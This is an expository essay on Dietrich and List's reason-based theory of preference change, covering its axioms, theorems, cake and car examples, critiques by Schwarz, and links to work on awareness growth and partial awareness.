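- **Axiom 1.** Only salient properties motivate. If $M_x=M_y$, then $x\sim_M y$.
- **Axiom 2.** New salient properties that neither alternative has make no difference. For states $M\subseteq M'$, if neither $x$ nor $y$ has any property in $M'\setminus M$, then $x\succsim_M y\iff x\succsim_{M'}y$.
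- **Axiom 3.** New salient properties that do not distinguish the alternatives make no difference. For states $M\subseteq M'$, if $x$ and $y$ have exactly the same properties in $M'\setminus M$, then $x\succsim_M y\iff x\succsim_{M'}y$.

Axiom 3 is stronger than Axiom 2. Suppose the cake-eater attends only to sweetness and then begins to attend to health as well. Under Axiom 2, her ranking of the two unhealthy cakes must stay the same. Under Axiom 3, her ranking of the two healthy ones must stay the same too. This is too strict for someone who likes sugar in a treat but not in a healthy breakfast cake. Her weighing relation might be

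$$\{H\}>\{S,H\}>\{S\}>\varnothing.$$

When she attends only to sweetness, she prefers the sweet healthy cake to the plain healthy one, but her preference reverses once health becomes salient. Dietrich and List generally defend only Axiom 2 because they want to allow one property's effect to depend on others.

Their first theorem concerns agents whose possible states are intersection-closed, which means that if $M_1$ and $M_2$ are possible states, so is $M_1\cap M_2$.

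**Theorem 1.** If $\mathcal{M}$ is intersection-closed, the agent's family of preference orders satisfies Axioms 1 and 2 if and only if it is property-based.

It is easy to check that property-based preferences satisfy the axioms. To prove the converse, it is natural to construct a weighing relation that ranks combination $A$ at or above combination $B$ whenever the agent, in some state, weakly prefers an alternative with salient properties $A$ to one with salient properties $B$. This construction could fail if, in another state, she ranked another pair of alternatives with the same two combinations the other way.

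Suppose that $x$ and $y$ show $A$ and $B$ in state $M$, and that $x'$ and $y'$ show $A$ and $B$ in state $M'$. Every property in $A$ and $B$ belongs to both states, and therefore to $M\cap M'$. In $M\cap M'$, $x$ and $x'$ still show exactly $A$, and $y$ and $y'$ exactly $B$. By Axiom 1, she is indifferent between $x$ and $x'$ and between $y$ and $y'$, so she must rank the two pairs the same way. Going from $M\cap M'$ to $M$ adds no property that $x$ or $y$ has, so by Axiom 2 their ranking doesn't change. The same is true of $x'$ and $y'$ in $M'$. The two pairs therefore have the same ranking in their original states, as the construction requires.

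This argument depends on $M\cap M'$ being a state the agent can be in. Dietrich and List show that the theorem fails without this condition. Their counterexample has three properties, $P$, $Q$ and $R$, and three alternatives. Alternative $a$ has $P$ and $Q$, $b$ has $P$ and $R$, and $c$ has none of them. The table gives the agent's ranking in each of her three possible states, along with the salient properties each alternative has.

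| State | $a$ shows | $b$ shows | $c$ shows | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\{P,Q,R\}$ | $\{P,Q\}$ | $\{P,R\}$ | $\varnothing$ | $a\sim b\sim c$ |
| $\{P,Q\}$ | $\{P,Q\}$ | $\{P\}$ | $\varnothing$ | $b\succ a\sim c$ |
| $\{P,R\}$ | $\{P\}$ | $\{P,R\}$ | $\varnothing$ | $b\sim c\succ a$ |

These preferences satisfy Axioms 1 and 2, but no weighing relation can produce them. In the second row $b$ shows only $P$ and beats $c$, so $\{P\}$ must rank above $\varnothing$. In the third row $a$ shows only $P$ and loses to $c$, so $\{P\}$ must rank below $\varnothing$.

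The missing state is $\{P\}$. If the agent could attend to $P$ alone, Axiom 2 would carry over $b\succ c$ from the second row and $c\succ a$ from the third, while Axiom 1 would make her indifferent between $a$ and $b$. These rankings are inconsistent, so the axioms would rule out her preferences. Whether an agent has a stable weighing relation therefore depends on both how orderly her preferences are and which properties she can attend to separately.

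The second theorem needs a stronger condition, that $\mathcal{M}$ is subset-closed, so that every subset of a possible state is also a possible state.

**Theorem 2.** If $\mathcal{M}$ is subset-closed, the agent's family of preference orders satisfies Axioms 1 and 3 if and only if a separable weighing relation can represent it.

A weighing relation is separable if adding the same further properties to two combinations never changes their ranking:

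$$A\geq B\iff A\cup T\geq B\cup T,$$

where $T$ has no properties in common with $A$ or $B$ and is consistent with each of them. The condition on $\mathcal{M}$ matters because Axiom 3 compares different states. If the agent has only one possible state, the axiom is trivially true of her, however much her properties interact.

### New cakes and new cars

A new cake is easy to rank if the agent has already ranked one with the same combination of properties. Suppose a baker introduces a carrot cake that is both sweet and healthy. By Axiom 1, the agent is indifferent between it and the old sweet and healthy cake in every state. But if the shop has never sold a cake with both properties, the agent's preferences over the other three cakes determine only that $\{H\}>\{S\}>\varnothing$. The original cake-eater would rank the new cake first and the breakfast-eater would rank it second, although they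 agree about the other three. The oatcake raised much the same problem for Lancaster's model.

Separability would require the new cake, which is both sweet and healthy, to come first. Because $\{H\}>\varnothing$, adding sweetness to both sides gives $\{S,H\}>\{S\}$, and because $\{S\}>\varnothing$, adding health to both sides gives $\{S,H\}>\{H\}$. This ranking is wrong for the breakfast-eater. With more properties, separability can leave part of the ranking undetermined even for agents who satisfy it. Someone who ranks three good properties in the order $A$, $B$, $C$ may or may not prefer $A$ alone to $B$ and $C$ together.

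New items can also reveal that the weighing relation was not a proper ranking. Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, describe three cars: a Monster Hummer that is fast and big, a Sports Beetle that is fast and environmentally friendly, and a Family Hybrid that is big and environmentally friendly. A buyer who attends to speed and size prefers the Beetle to the Hybrid, so for her "fast" outranks "big". When she attends to size and the environment, she prefers the Hummer to the Beetle, so "big" outranks "environmentally friendly". When she attends to speed and the environment, she prefers the Hybrid to the Hummer, so "environmentally friendly" outranks "fast". Her weighing relation is cyclic, yet her preferences over the three cars are complete and transitive in every state.

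Suppose a dealer adds a Ferrari that is only fast, an old diesel van that is only big, and an Eco-Prius that is only environmentally friendly. If the buyer attends to all three properties and keeps her weighing relation, she prefers the Ferrari to the van, the van to the Prius, and the Prius to the Ferrari. To rank the new cars transitively, she has to change at least one of these comparisons, which would alter her ranking of two old cars in some state. She therefore can't satisfy both preservation and coverage, even though none of the properties is new. Dietrich and List prove that the weighing relation can always be complete and transitive if, for every consistent combination of properties, some alternative has exactly those properties, and if the properties salient in any two states can also be salient together. The first condition is hard to meet in a market that is still adding products.

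The same paper extends the model to uncertainty. Under suitable conditions, a function $W$ gives each combination of properties a number, and the agent ranks uncertain prospects by the expected value of

$$u_M(x)=W(M_x).$$

The utility function then depends on the motivational state $M$. Standard theory is the special case in which $M$ never changes and contains enough properties to tell the alternatives apart.

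### Politeness and the smell of chocolate

Some of the things people care about depend on the context of a choice as well as on the alternative itself. A dinner guest may avoid taking the last apple in a basket because it would be impolite, but the same apple would be fine to take if there were two. Lancaster's model cannot represent this difference, because the apple's column in $B$ is the same whatever else is in the basket.

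Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, solve this by attaching properties to pairs $(x,K)$, where $x$ is an alternative and $K$ is the context in which the agent chooses. A context includes the available alternatives and can include other circumstances, such as background music. There are then three kinds of property. An option property, such as "big", depends only on $x$. A context property, such as "the basket contains chocolate", depends only on $K$. A relational property, such as "not the last fruit of its kind", depends on both. If $\mathcal{P}(x,K)$ is the set of all properties of the pair and $M(K)$ the set of properties that are salient in context $K$, the agent perceives $x$ as the combination

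$$x_K=\mathcal{P}(x,K)\cap M(K),$$

and chooses the available alternative whose combination ranks highest.

The paper illustrates this with four dinner guests. A fruit is "polite" if it is not the last of its kind. The first basket holds two small apples and a big banana, and the second also holds a small chocolate-covered pear.

| Guest | Salient properties | Choice from the first basket | Choice from the second basket |
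|---|---|---|---|
| Bonnie | size | banana | banana |
| Pauline | size and politeness | an apple | an apple |
| Coco | none, but size if there is chocolate | any fruit | banana |
| William | size and politeness, but only size if there is chocolate | an apple | banana |

Pauline ranks any polite fruit above any impolite one and chooses between equally polite fruits by size. If another guest takes one of the apples from the first basket, neither remaining fruit is polite, and she takes the banana. No single preference order over the fruits can explain why she passes over the banana in one case and takes it in the other, since the same apple and banana are available both times.

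Dietrich and List call Pauline's motivation context-related, because it includes properties that depend on the context. Coco's is context-variant, because different properties become salient to him in different contexts. William's is both, because he has the same weighing relation as Pauline but forgets his manners when he smells chocolate. Dietrich and List associate context-relatedness with sophisticated behaviour, such as following social norms, and context-variance with limits on rationality, such as being swayed by how a question is worded. They don't claim that either association always holds.

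The difference matters for fidelity, the test of whether a ranking is the one the agent's values support. Someone choosing fruit for William could copy what he does near chocolate or what he does away from it. His weighing relation is the same in both cases, so choosing between them requires a further judgement about which properties he ought to attend to. Dietrich and List address this by distinguishing motivating reasons from normative ones, which determine the preferences an agent ought to have. In their example, cheap oil may motivate a policymaker to support an invasion without justifying it. The formalism can represent either kind of reason, but it doesn't determine which reasons are normative.

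The 2016 paper also considers how to predict choices among new alternatives. Suppose we have watched Bonnie choose between apples and bananas, and she now finds a big mango and a small kiwi. If size is still all she cares about, she perceives "big" and "small" as before, and we can predict that she will take the mango. Dietrich and List define three prediction rules, which differ in how closely the new context must resemble an old one. Even the least strict rule requires that the alternatives, as the agent perceives them, match those in some context where we have already observed her. These rules work well for new fruit of familiar sizes but make no prediction about a combination of properties she has never faced, such as a cake that is both sweet and healthy.

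### Neighbouring models

In *Dietrich and List on reasons*, Schwarz calls the theory a "rebranded version of multi-attribute utility theory", with some added flexibility. Multi-attribute utility theory is a standard tool of decision analysis, in which an analyst describes each alternative by a list of attributes and finds a utility function over the lists. Schwarz admires multi-attribute utility theory, and considers Dietrich and List's model new in that it lets the relevant attributes vary between decisions.

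The resemblance is closest in an earlier version of the model. Dietrich and List (2011), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, place alternatives in a space with $k$ dimensions, some set $S$ of which is salient. For example, a voter may judge parties only by where they stand on the economy and later start to care about religion. Given two axioms in the same spirit as those above, continuous preferences, and at least three dimensions that matter to the agent when salient alone, she prefers alternatives with a higher total

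$$u_S(x)=\sum_{j\in S}v_j(x_j).$$

If $S$ always contains every dimension, this is the ordinary additive form of multi-attribute utility. The model adds that the same functions $v_j$ apply when $S$ changes. The axioms let an analyst use only $k$ functions of one variable, where she might otherwise need a separate utility function for each of the $2^k$ possible sets of salient dimensions. But she has to assume that the dimensions don't interact, which the 2013 model does not require.

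In 2009, Dick de Jongh and Fenrong Liu proposed another property-based theory, in which an agent ranks single properties by priority. She prefers $x$ to $y$ if $x$ has the most important property on which they differ. If health has priority over sweetness, this gives the first row of the cake table. But a priority order always puts an alternative with only the top property above one that has all the others but lacks it, and it treats every property as desirable, so it can't describe the breakfast-eater. Dietrich and List point out that de Jongh and Liu's theory is a special case of their own model, with one motivational state and a lexicographic weighing relation, which compares combinations property by property in order of importance. They also note that preferences in this theory change only when the priorities do.

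Ceteris paribus networks, a tool from computer science, can describe the breakfast-eater. For each property, such a network records whether the agent wants it, other things being equal, and the answer can depend on the other properties. It might record that she prefers healthy cakes, and prefers sweet ones only if they are unhealthy. Together, these preferences rank all four cakes. If she instead likes both properties unconditionally, a basic network doesn't determine whether she prefers the cake that is only healthy or the one that is only sweet. A weighing relation has to determine this if she could attend to both properties at once. The networks also don't represent shifts in attention, so the cake-eater would need a different one for each motivational state.

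Osherson and Weinstein's *Quantified preference logic* (2012) builds on a logic that treats reasons as scales of value and was partly inspired by Dietrich and List's early work. In their example, dinner with both Barack Obama and Mitt Romney would be livelier than dinner with Obama alone but would give the diner less chance to influence policy. The diner imagines each dinner and compares the situations that come to mind, using whichever scales are relevant. The Dietrich–List model takes this imagining for granted, since its agent starts with a list of alternatives whose properties are already settled.

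### Whether the model can explain anything

The model gives a theorist so much freedom to choose the properties, the motivational states and the weighing relation that it might explain any behaviour. If someone eats cake on Monday and refuses it on Tuesday, we can always say that health became salient overnight.

Dietrich and List reply that the model becomes testable once we add a hypothesis about which motivational states are possible, which observable contexts produce which states, or what the weighing relation is like. If an agent never attends to more than three properties at once, for example, she can distinguish at most $2^3=8$ combinations, so sorting the alternatives into nine levels of preference would refute the hypothesis. If every context produces the same state, the model reduces to standard theory, which is testable. If the weighing relation is separable, adding the same properties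 to two alternatives should not reverse their ranking as long as the motivational state stays the same.

The 2016 paper gives a fuller answer, proving that a given list of properties can explain an agent's choices only if those choices meet certain consistency conditions. One is that if two available alternatives have the same listed properties, she must choose both or neither (choosing both means she would be happy with either). Another restriction is that the same properties must be salient in any two contexts with the same context properties, which prevents theorists from inventing shifts of attention.

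But the conditions rule anything out only if the list of properties is suitably limited. Dietrich and List show that a list including properties such as "being this apple in this basket" can explain any choices, though not in an illuminating way. They add that standard theory has the same weakness. If an economist counts an apple in one basket and the same apple in another as different alternatives, each alternative appears in only one context, and some preference relation will fit whatever the agent does.

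This does answer the charge that the model is untestable in principle, but the tests are mostly toy examples, and the 2013 paper leaves a detailed empirical comparison with rival theories to other work. Dietrich and List also discuss an apparent counterexample to Axiom 2, in which a man prefers McDonald's to an organic vegan restaurant. When the property "Bordeaux wine is served" becomes salient to him, he switches to the vegan restaurant, although neither place serves wine. Dietrich and List answer that another property, such as "the food is sophisticated", must have become salient at the same time. This is plausible, but a theorist who can add properties after seeing the choice can defend the axiom against almost any counterexample.

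Dietrich and List defend auxiliary assumptions by comparing the list of properties to Vulcan, an unseen planet that Urbain Le Verrier proposed to reconcile Mercury's orbit with Newton's theory. The comparison is fair, but Vulcan does not exist, so it also shows that an assumption can reconcile a theory with the evidence and still be false. To test the model properly, a theorist would have to fix the list in advance, and the model offers little help in choosing it. Whether choices can reveal which properties belong on the list is a separate problem.

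### Rain as a reason

The objection that Schwarz develops at most length is about what the model counts as a reason. Someone walks in the rain with an umbrella. Asked for her reason, she would naturally say that it is raining. But the alternatives in the model have to specify everything she cares about, so the comparison is roughly between these two:

- It is raining, she has an umbrella, her arm is in a slightly awkward position, and she stays warm and dry.
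- It is raining, she has no umbrella, her hands are free, and she gets cold and wet.

It is raining in both cases, and unless she has a basic desire for rain, the rain isn't what makes the first better. She values staying warm and dry. Rain is a reason to carry the umbrella because it connects the umbrella to something she values.

Schwarz concludes that there are two kinds of reason. Some reasons are things that ultimately matter to the agent, and the Dietrich–List model describes these well. Others are facts about the world that show how an action would promote what matters to her, and the model leaves these out. Many everyday reasons are of the second kind, such as buying coffee because it will probably keep one awake in a meeting. Dietrich and List themselves give the availability of coffee at a café as a motivating reason for someone who craves coffee to go there. This looks more like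 a fact about how to get what she wants than something she values for itself.

A defender could treat rain as a context property and let it interact with the umbrella. The weighing relation might then include

$$\{\text{rain},\text{umbrella}\}>\{\text{rain}\}\quad\text{and}\quad\varnothing>\{\text{umbrella}\}.$$

This is not separable, but the general model allows it, and it predicts the right behaviour. However, the weighing relation now includes a belief about what umbrellas do. If she learns that hers leaks, she will stop preferring to carry it in the rain, and her weighing relation will have changed even though she values being dry just as much as before.

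The extension to uncertainty handles the case better. Carrying the umbrella becomes a prospect with some probability of leaving her dry. The rain and the leak affect only the probabilities, while $W$, which ranks combinations of the properties she cares about, stays the same. This gives the right preferences, but the rain is then one of her beliefs, not one of her reasons, so Schwarz is right that the model describes only part of what people mean by a reason. *A formal framework for deliberated judgment*, a 2018 proposal for decision analysis that gives arguments a larger role, makes a similar but more general complaint and finds that a large gap remains between philosophical and choice-theoretic approaches despite Dietrich and List's efforts.

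Schwarz also asks what makes a property salient. Suppose a café serves coffee in red cups and tea in blue ones, and a customer prefers the coffee for its taste. A theorist who named "in a red cup" as her only salient property would predict this choice correctly. But if the café began serving coffee in blue cups, she would still want it, and the theorist's explanation would not predict that. We could rule out the cup's colour by defining the salient properties as the ones that are her reasons, but then the model can't also explain what reasons are, and it becomes unclear what attention has to do with it.

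## What happens to preferences when a new property is noticed

Dietrich and List mention awareness, attention and emotional response as possible readings of salience. On the awareness reading, a property becomes salient when the agent becomes aware of it. Their paper *A reason-based theory of rational choice* describes a similar account, on which a property starts to motivate an agent once she distinguishes the things that have it from the things that lack it. Nobody's choices depend on whether the number of grains of sand in the world is even, because nobody sorts the possibilities that way. Dietrich and List suspect that drawing the distinction is necessary but may not be enough. A policymaker may know that one policy leads to war and another doesn't, and still be unmoved because she doesn't really understand what a war involves.

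If we read salience as awareness, Axioms 2 and 3 become rules about learning. Both compare an agent's preferences before and after her motivational state grows, so they determine which of her old preferences must survive when she notices a new property.

### A vegan label

Suppose the baker starts labelling the vegan cakes, and the cake-eater, who had never thought about this, begins to care whether a cake is vegan. With three properties, sweet ($S$), healthy ($H$) and vegan ($V$), there are $2^3=8$ kinds of cake and 28 pairs to compare. She can read every label, so she has all the information she needs about the cakes. Dietrich and List don't work through a case like this.

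Before she noticed the labels, she ranked the eight cakes by sweetness and health alone. Each vegan cake tied with its non-vegan twin, so she had 4 ties and 24 strict preferences. Axiom 2 covers pairs in which both cakes lack the new property, so it preserves her ranking of the four non-vegan cakes (6 pairs). Axiom 3 also covers pairs in which both cakes have the property, so it preserves her ranking of the four vegan cakes too, for a total of 12 pairs. Neither axiom applies to the other 16 pairs, in which one cake is vegan and the other isn't.

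If we ignore ties, the number of complete rankings she could end up with is as follows.

| Rule | Pairs it fixes | Possible strict rankings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40,320 |
| Axiom 2 | 6 | 1,680 |
| Axiom 3, applied when she notices the labels | 12 | 70 |
| Full separability | 12 | 12 |

The 70 rankings are all the ways to merge two lists of four cakes while keeping each list in order. Choosing which four of the eight places go to the vegan cakes determines the ranking.

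Full separability does not settle her preference between any further pair by itself, but it makes her preferences over the remaining pairs depend on one another. For example, if she prefers a cake that is only vegan to one that is only sweet, she must also prefer a healthy vegan cake to a healthy sweet one. By Theorem 2, Axiom 3 has the same effect if she can attend to any subset of the three properties.

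With three properties, every strict separable ranking can be produced by giving each property a weight and adding up. Let the weights be $s$, $h$ and $v$, with $h>s>0$ because she puts health above sweetness and likes both. If she likes cakes to be vegan, there are six possible rankings, depending on the size of $v$. (Here $HV$ is the cake that is healthy and vegan but not sweet, and $\varnothing$ is the cake with none of the properties.)

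| Weight of "vegan" | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| below both $s$ and $h-s$ | $SHV, SH, HV, H, SV, S, V, \varnothing$ |
| between $h-s$ and $s$, if $s$ is larger | $SHV, SH, HV, SV, H, S, V, \varnothing$ |
| between $s$ and $h-s$, if $h-s$ is larger | $SHV, HV, SH, H, SV, V, S, \varnothing$ |
| above both $s$ and $h-s$, below $h$ | $SHV, HV, SH, SV, H, V, S, \varnothing$ |
| between $h$ and $h+s$ | $SHV, HV, SV, SH, V, H, S, \varnothing$ |
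| above $h+s$ | $SHV, HV, SV, V, SH, H, S, \varnothing$ |

If she dislikes vegan cakes, there are six more rankings, formed by swapping each vegan cake with its non-vegan counterpart, for a total of 12. Counting separable rankings in general is much harder. *Separable Preference Orders* (Hodge 2002) treats it as a research problem and gives formulas for several related classes.

Separability lets us find out which of the 12 rankings is hers by asking her for at most four comparisons, such as whether she prefers the cake that is only vegan to the one that is only healthy. If we apply Axiom 3 only when she notices the labels, we might need seven. Even in the best case we have to ask her something, because her old preferences are compatible with all 12 rankings, including one that puts every vegan cake first and one that puts every vegan cake last.

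She could preserve all of her old strict preferences, including the 12 between a vegan and a non-vegan cake, and use the labels only to break ties between twins. Sixteen rankings do this, and two of them are separable, the one in the first row of the table and its mirror image. But she would be deciding in advance that nothing she notices later can outweigh anything she already cares about. That would be a bad rule for the shopper who learns that some jacket coatings shed harmful chemicals.

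Axiom 3 can also preserve too much, as it did for the breakfast-eater. If the cake-eater feels that picking a vegan cake is virtuous enough for one day, she may start to prefer the sweet vegan cake to the healthy one.

### "Vegan" and "non-vegan"

The 6 pairs that Axiom 2 preserves depend on how the baker words the label. Suppose the baker instead marks the cakes that contain animal products, so that the newly salient property is "non-vegan". The four vegan cakes lack this property, so Axiom 2 now preserves only her ranking of those four. If the baker labels every cake "vegan" or "non-vegan" and both properties become salient together, every cake has a newly salient property, and Axiom 2 preserves no pairs. Axiom 3 preserves the same 12 pairs in all three cases, because two cakes that agree on "vegan" also agree on "non-vegan".

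The difference arises because the model represents the agent's perception of a cake by listing the salient properties it has and omitting those it lacks. Before the labels appear, she perceives any sweet and healthy cake as $\{S,H\}$. Once "vegan" is salient, she still perceives a sweet and healthy non-vegan cake as $\{S,H\}$. The model therefore treats a cake she knows isn't vegan the same as one for which the question has never occurred to her, and a single weighing relation must rank them equally. If "non-vegan" is the salient property instead, the model treats vegan cakes this way.

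A defender could say that this is a fact about people. Shoppers may well respond differently to a green "vegan" sticker than to a warning about eggs, even though they can work out the same thing from either label. That is a reasonable hypothesis about attention, but it is much less convincing as a rule for what someone should prefer once she knows which cakes are vegan, because she knows the same facts whichever label the baker used.

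### Whether the fixed list has returned

The 16 open pairs suggest a more general objection to the idea that a weighing relation carries an agent's values over to a new description of the world.

1. A ranking of a fixed list doesn't determine where to put something that isn't on the list.
2. A weighing relation is itself a ranking of a list. The items on it are combinations of properties, all drawn from some set $\mathcal{P}$.
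3. The cake-eater's weighing relation can determine her preferences after she notices the labels only if it already ranks the combinations that include "vegan".
4. So if the relation is to stay the same whatever she notices, $\mathcal{P}$ must contain every property she will ever notice, and the relation must already rank every combination of them that she could come to compare.
5. If she notices a property outside $\mathcal{P}$, she has to extend the relation, and the old relation leaves open how.

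On this argument, the theory still assumes a fixed list, but of properties rather than alternatives. The bar with caffeine raised the same problem for Lancaster's model.

Dietrich and List's text supports the second and fourth steps. They say that little depends on how widely we define $\mathcal{P}$, as long as it includes everything that could come to motivate the agent. They also say that an agent who can consider an alternative for every possible combination has "a kind of 'Olympian perspective'", which someone who has just discovered a new property is far from having.

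Economic models of unawareness often have the same structure. Schipper and Zhang (2025), in *Matching, Unanticipated Experiences, Divorce, Flirting, Rematching, Etc*, model couples whose preferences change as they live together, for example because one spouse becomes aware of a trait in the other that she had never considered. Preferences can change only through such discoveries. The model has a separate state space for each subset of a given list of characteristics, and a rule that determines which experiences make people aware of which characteristics. The modeller specifies in advance everything the spouses will discover and what they will then prefer, though the spouses don't know what they will discover. Schipper and Zhang also show that a couple can settle into a stable match while unaware of some characteristics, in which case their preferences stay the same only because nothing in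 their life together reveals those characteristics.

The argument seems right about new properties, but it is easy to overstate, and there are three good replies to the conclusion that nothing has been gained.

One advantage of defining preferences over properties is that a list of properties can be far shorter than the list of things it ranks. Twenty yes-or-no properties have $2^{20}$, or about a million, combinations. If the properties don't interact, twenty weights are enough to rank them all. A twenty-first property adds another million combinations but needs only one more weight. The traveller choosing a holiday also needs only one number for Dubrovnik, but she learns nothing from it about any other city. This advantage depends on separability, or something close to it. For someone like the breakfast-eater, who likes sugar in a treat but not in a healthy cake, a new property may interact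 with every combination of the old ones.

Another reply is that many new properties are combinations of old ones. A vegan cake is one made without eggs, milk, butter or honey. If the cake-eater already has views about each of these, she can evaluate vegan cakes without forming any new basic preference. Learning that a jacket coating is toxic may similarly give the shopper a new reason based on an old concern for her health. This probably covers a large share of everyday discoveries, but it works only if her old properties already distinguish the cakes. A vegan cake and a non-vegan cake that are both sweet and healthy have the same entries for $S$ and $H$, so they agree on every property that can be defined from those two. Combining old properties also won't give her reasons for caring about vegan cakes if those reasons are unrelated to anything she cared about before.

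The third reply is that the agent doesn't need a list. Dietrich and List say she need not have direct access to her weighing relation, and that on the thinnest reading the relation describes how she is disposed to choose. A person can be disposed to prefer vegan cakes before she has heard of them, much as a glass can be fragile before anyone drops it.

### Attitudes to things one has never considered

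Philosophers have discussed this reply most fully for beliefs, where they distinguish two ways awareness can grow. In refinement, the agent divides a possibility she already had, as when she notices that a cold and cloudy day might be humid or not. In expansion, she adds a possibility that excludes all the others, as when she realises that a day she expected to be cloudy, rainy, snowy or sunny might instead be misty. The vegan label is a refinement, since it divides each of four kinds of cake in two. Richard Bradley proposes a conservative rule for both cases. Dividing a possibility shouldn't by itself change the agent's attitudes to it, and adding one shouldn't change her relative beliefs and preferences among the old ones.

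Anna Mahtani's *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* gives two examples that challenge this rule. In the first, you are staying with Bob, who rents a room from his live-in landlord, and you hear singing in the shower. You think the singer is equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. You would naturally lower the probability of each man, perhaps from 0.5 to 0.4, so the probability that the singer is a tenant rises from 0.5 to 0.6. In the second, a fair coin is about to be tossed, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. Then you learn that some coins have Stonehenge on that side. The probability of tails should stay at 0.5, and only the probability of a lion should fall.

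Before the discovery, your probabilities have the same structure in both cases. Two options have probability 0.5 each, and the second has both a broad description ("a tenant", "tails") and a narrow one ("Bob", "a lion"). Yet in the shower case you should keep the ratio between the landlord and Bob fixed, while in the coin case you should keep the ratio between heads and tails fixed, so no rule that uses only the old probabilities can give both answers. Bradley's rule in its general form does worse, because it requires the broad and narrow descriptions to stay equally likely, which gives the new possibility a probability of zero.

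Mahtani concludes that people have attitudes to propositions they have never consciously considered. Her best evidence comes from cases of surprise. A first-time visitor to a small flat that looks like shared accommodation won't be astonished to hear that it has another tenant, but an old friend who has often stayed there will be. Neither guest had thought of the possibility, so something else about them must explain the difference.

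Much the same seems true of preferences. Two people might rank the four original cakes identically and never have thought about where eggs come from, though one kept hens as a child and was fond of them. When the labels appear, they will probably respond differently, and it would be strange to say that their values were the same until then.

This is a good answer to the charge that a weighing relation requires an agent to have an impossibly long list in her head. It is less useful for predicting what she will prefer, because the obvious way to discover her disposition is to tell her about the labels and see what she does. She may also have more than one disposition. If she would come to care about vegan cakes after reading a leaflet about farming but not after reading a restaurant review, there may be no single ranking that she had all along. Mahtani sets aside radically new concepts and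 transformative experiences, which are the cases where it is least plausible that the agent already had an attitude.

Formal rules of rationality may not fill this gap either. Stefánsson, summarising his work with Katie Steele, says there are hardly any general constraints on how a rational agent responds when her awareness grows, but argues that there are surprisingly strict ones on how she can expect to respond to growth she anticipates. Those strict constraints apply to her forecasts and don't determine what she should think of vegan cakes.

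### Two ways to keep preferences fixed

Many economists would rather explain the cake-eater's behaviour without assuming that her basic preferences change. Dietrich and List consider two ways of doing this.

The informational route describes the alternatives more finely. On this view, "a sweet and healthy cake" is a gamble between a vegan cake and a non-vegan one, not a basic alternative, and the cake-eater had fixed preferences over those two cakes from the start. Suppose that sweetness is worth 1 to her, health 2 and being vegan 4, and that she thinks each cake has a one in ten chance of being vegan. She values a sweet and healthy cake at $3+0.4=3.4$ and one that is healthy but not sweet at $2+0.4=2.4$, so she prefers the sweet one. She then reads the labels and finds that the plainer cake is vegan and the sweet one isn't. Their values are now 6 and 3, so her preference reverses. She has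 updated her probabilities on new evidence, which is Bayesian learning, and her basic preferences haven't changed.

Dietrich and List doubt that Bayesian learning can explain these preference changes in general. A Bayesian can learn only about outcomes to which she already gave some probability, so she can't have been unaware of them. She is also consistent over time, whereas a man fighting alcoholism may refuse to enter a bar because he predicts that the attractions of wine will become salient inside and reverse his preference. And since evidence only rules possibilities out, she can't keep switching between two preferences as her surroundings change unless we describe her alternatives in enormous detail. It is implausible that a real person has beliefs and preferences about alternatives described in that much detail.

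The objections about the bar and the repeated switching are good if salience is attention, which comes and goes, but they matter less if salience is awareness. Although people forget things, the cake-eater is unlikely to become unaware of veganism every time she leaves the bakery. The most important objection here, about outcomes she had never considered, is disputed. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson (2024) argues that orthodox Bayesianism is well suited to growing awareness, which she understands as an increase in a person's capacity to discern possibilities. On her view, Bayesianism doesn't need the supposedly defective "catch-all" propositions, such as "something I haven't thought of", that critics say it does.

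Even if de Canson is right about beliefs, the cake-eater still needs values for the possibilities she can now tell apart. Her old values do restrict these a little. In Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, the value of a broad possibility is the average of its more specific versions, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose she valued a sweet and healthy cake at 3 and, on noticing the distinction, thinks that one in ten is vegan. If she keeps the old value for a cake whose label she can't see, then

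$$3=0.1\,u(\text{vegan})+0.9\,u(\text{non-vegan}).$$

The pairs 12 and 2, 3 and 3, and −6 and 4 all satisfy this equation. She keeps the same preferences between unlabelled cakes in all three cases, but once she reads the labels she may love vegan cakes, be indifferent to them or avoid them.

Dietrich and List find a second strategy more promising, which they call the double-ontology route. It separates the alternatives as the modeller describes them, $X$, from the alternatives as the agent perceives them, $\mathcal{X}$. In each context $C$, a perception function $p_C$ takes every objective alternative to a subjective one. The agent has one fixed preference relation $\geq$ over the subjective alternatives, and her preferences over the objective ones follow from it:

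$$x\succsim_C y\iff p_C(x)\geq p_C(y).$$

Someone who can't tell a caffè latte from an Australian flat white perceives them as the same drink and is indifferent between them. If she learns to taste the difference, $p_C$ changes to map them to two different perceived drinks, and she may then prefer one. For the cake-eater, $p_C$ maps the eight cakes to four perceived cakes before she notices the labels and to eight afterwards.

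If the subjective alternatives are combinations of salient properties, the double-ontology account restates the original model. The weighing relation becomes the fixed preference, and changes in motivational state become changes in perception. Dietrich and List say that the choice between the two descriptions is partly a matter of taste, and that psychology may have to settle it. They prefer the double-ontology route to the informational one because it doesn't require the agent to have beliefs about distinctions she hasn't drawn. It also lets her perceive the wine one way outside the bar and another way inside it.

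This approach still faces the argument about the fixed list. The fixed preference ranks the members of $\mathcal{X}$, so $\mathcal{X}$ has to contain everything the agent could ever come to perceive. The modeller can also divide the "objective" set $X$ only as finely as their vocabulary allows. If neither the cake-eater nor the modeller has heard of veganism, the function's domain and codomain each contain only four cakes, and no change in $p_C$ can produce the other four.

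### Caring about a property one cannot name

All of these models treat awareness of a property as all or nothing, but people often know that a relevant difference exists before they know what it is. *Partial Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2018) gives a logic for this situation. The logic is built from objects, properties that objects have or lack, and concepts, which are defined by combining properties with "and", "or" and "not". An agent can be aware of a concept without being aware of the properties that define it.

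Their example is someone shopping for a computer. She has read in a magazine that quantum computers can factor large numbers quickly, but she has never heard of qubits. A quantum computer ($Q$) is by definition a computer ($C$) with a certain quantum property. She is unaware of that property, but she knows that there is one:

$$\exists P\,\forall x\,\big(Q(x)\Leftrightarrow C(x)\wedge P(x)\big).$$

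She can therefore reason about what a quantum computer would be worth to her, which someone who had never heard of quantum computers could not do.

Halpern and Piermont consider three conditions on how such an agent values objects.

- **A1.** Objects with the same properties have the same value, whether or not she is aware of those properties.
- **A2.** Objects have the same value if they agree on every property and every concept that she is aware of.
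- **A3.** Objects have the same value if they agree on every property that she is aware of.

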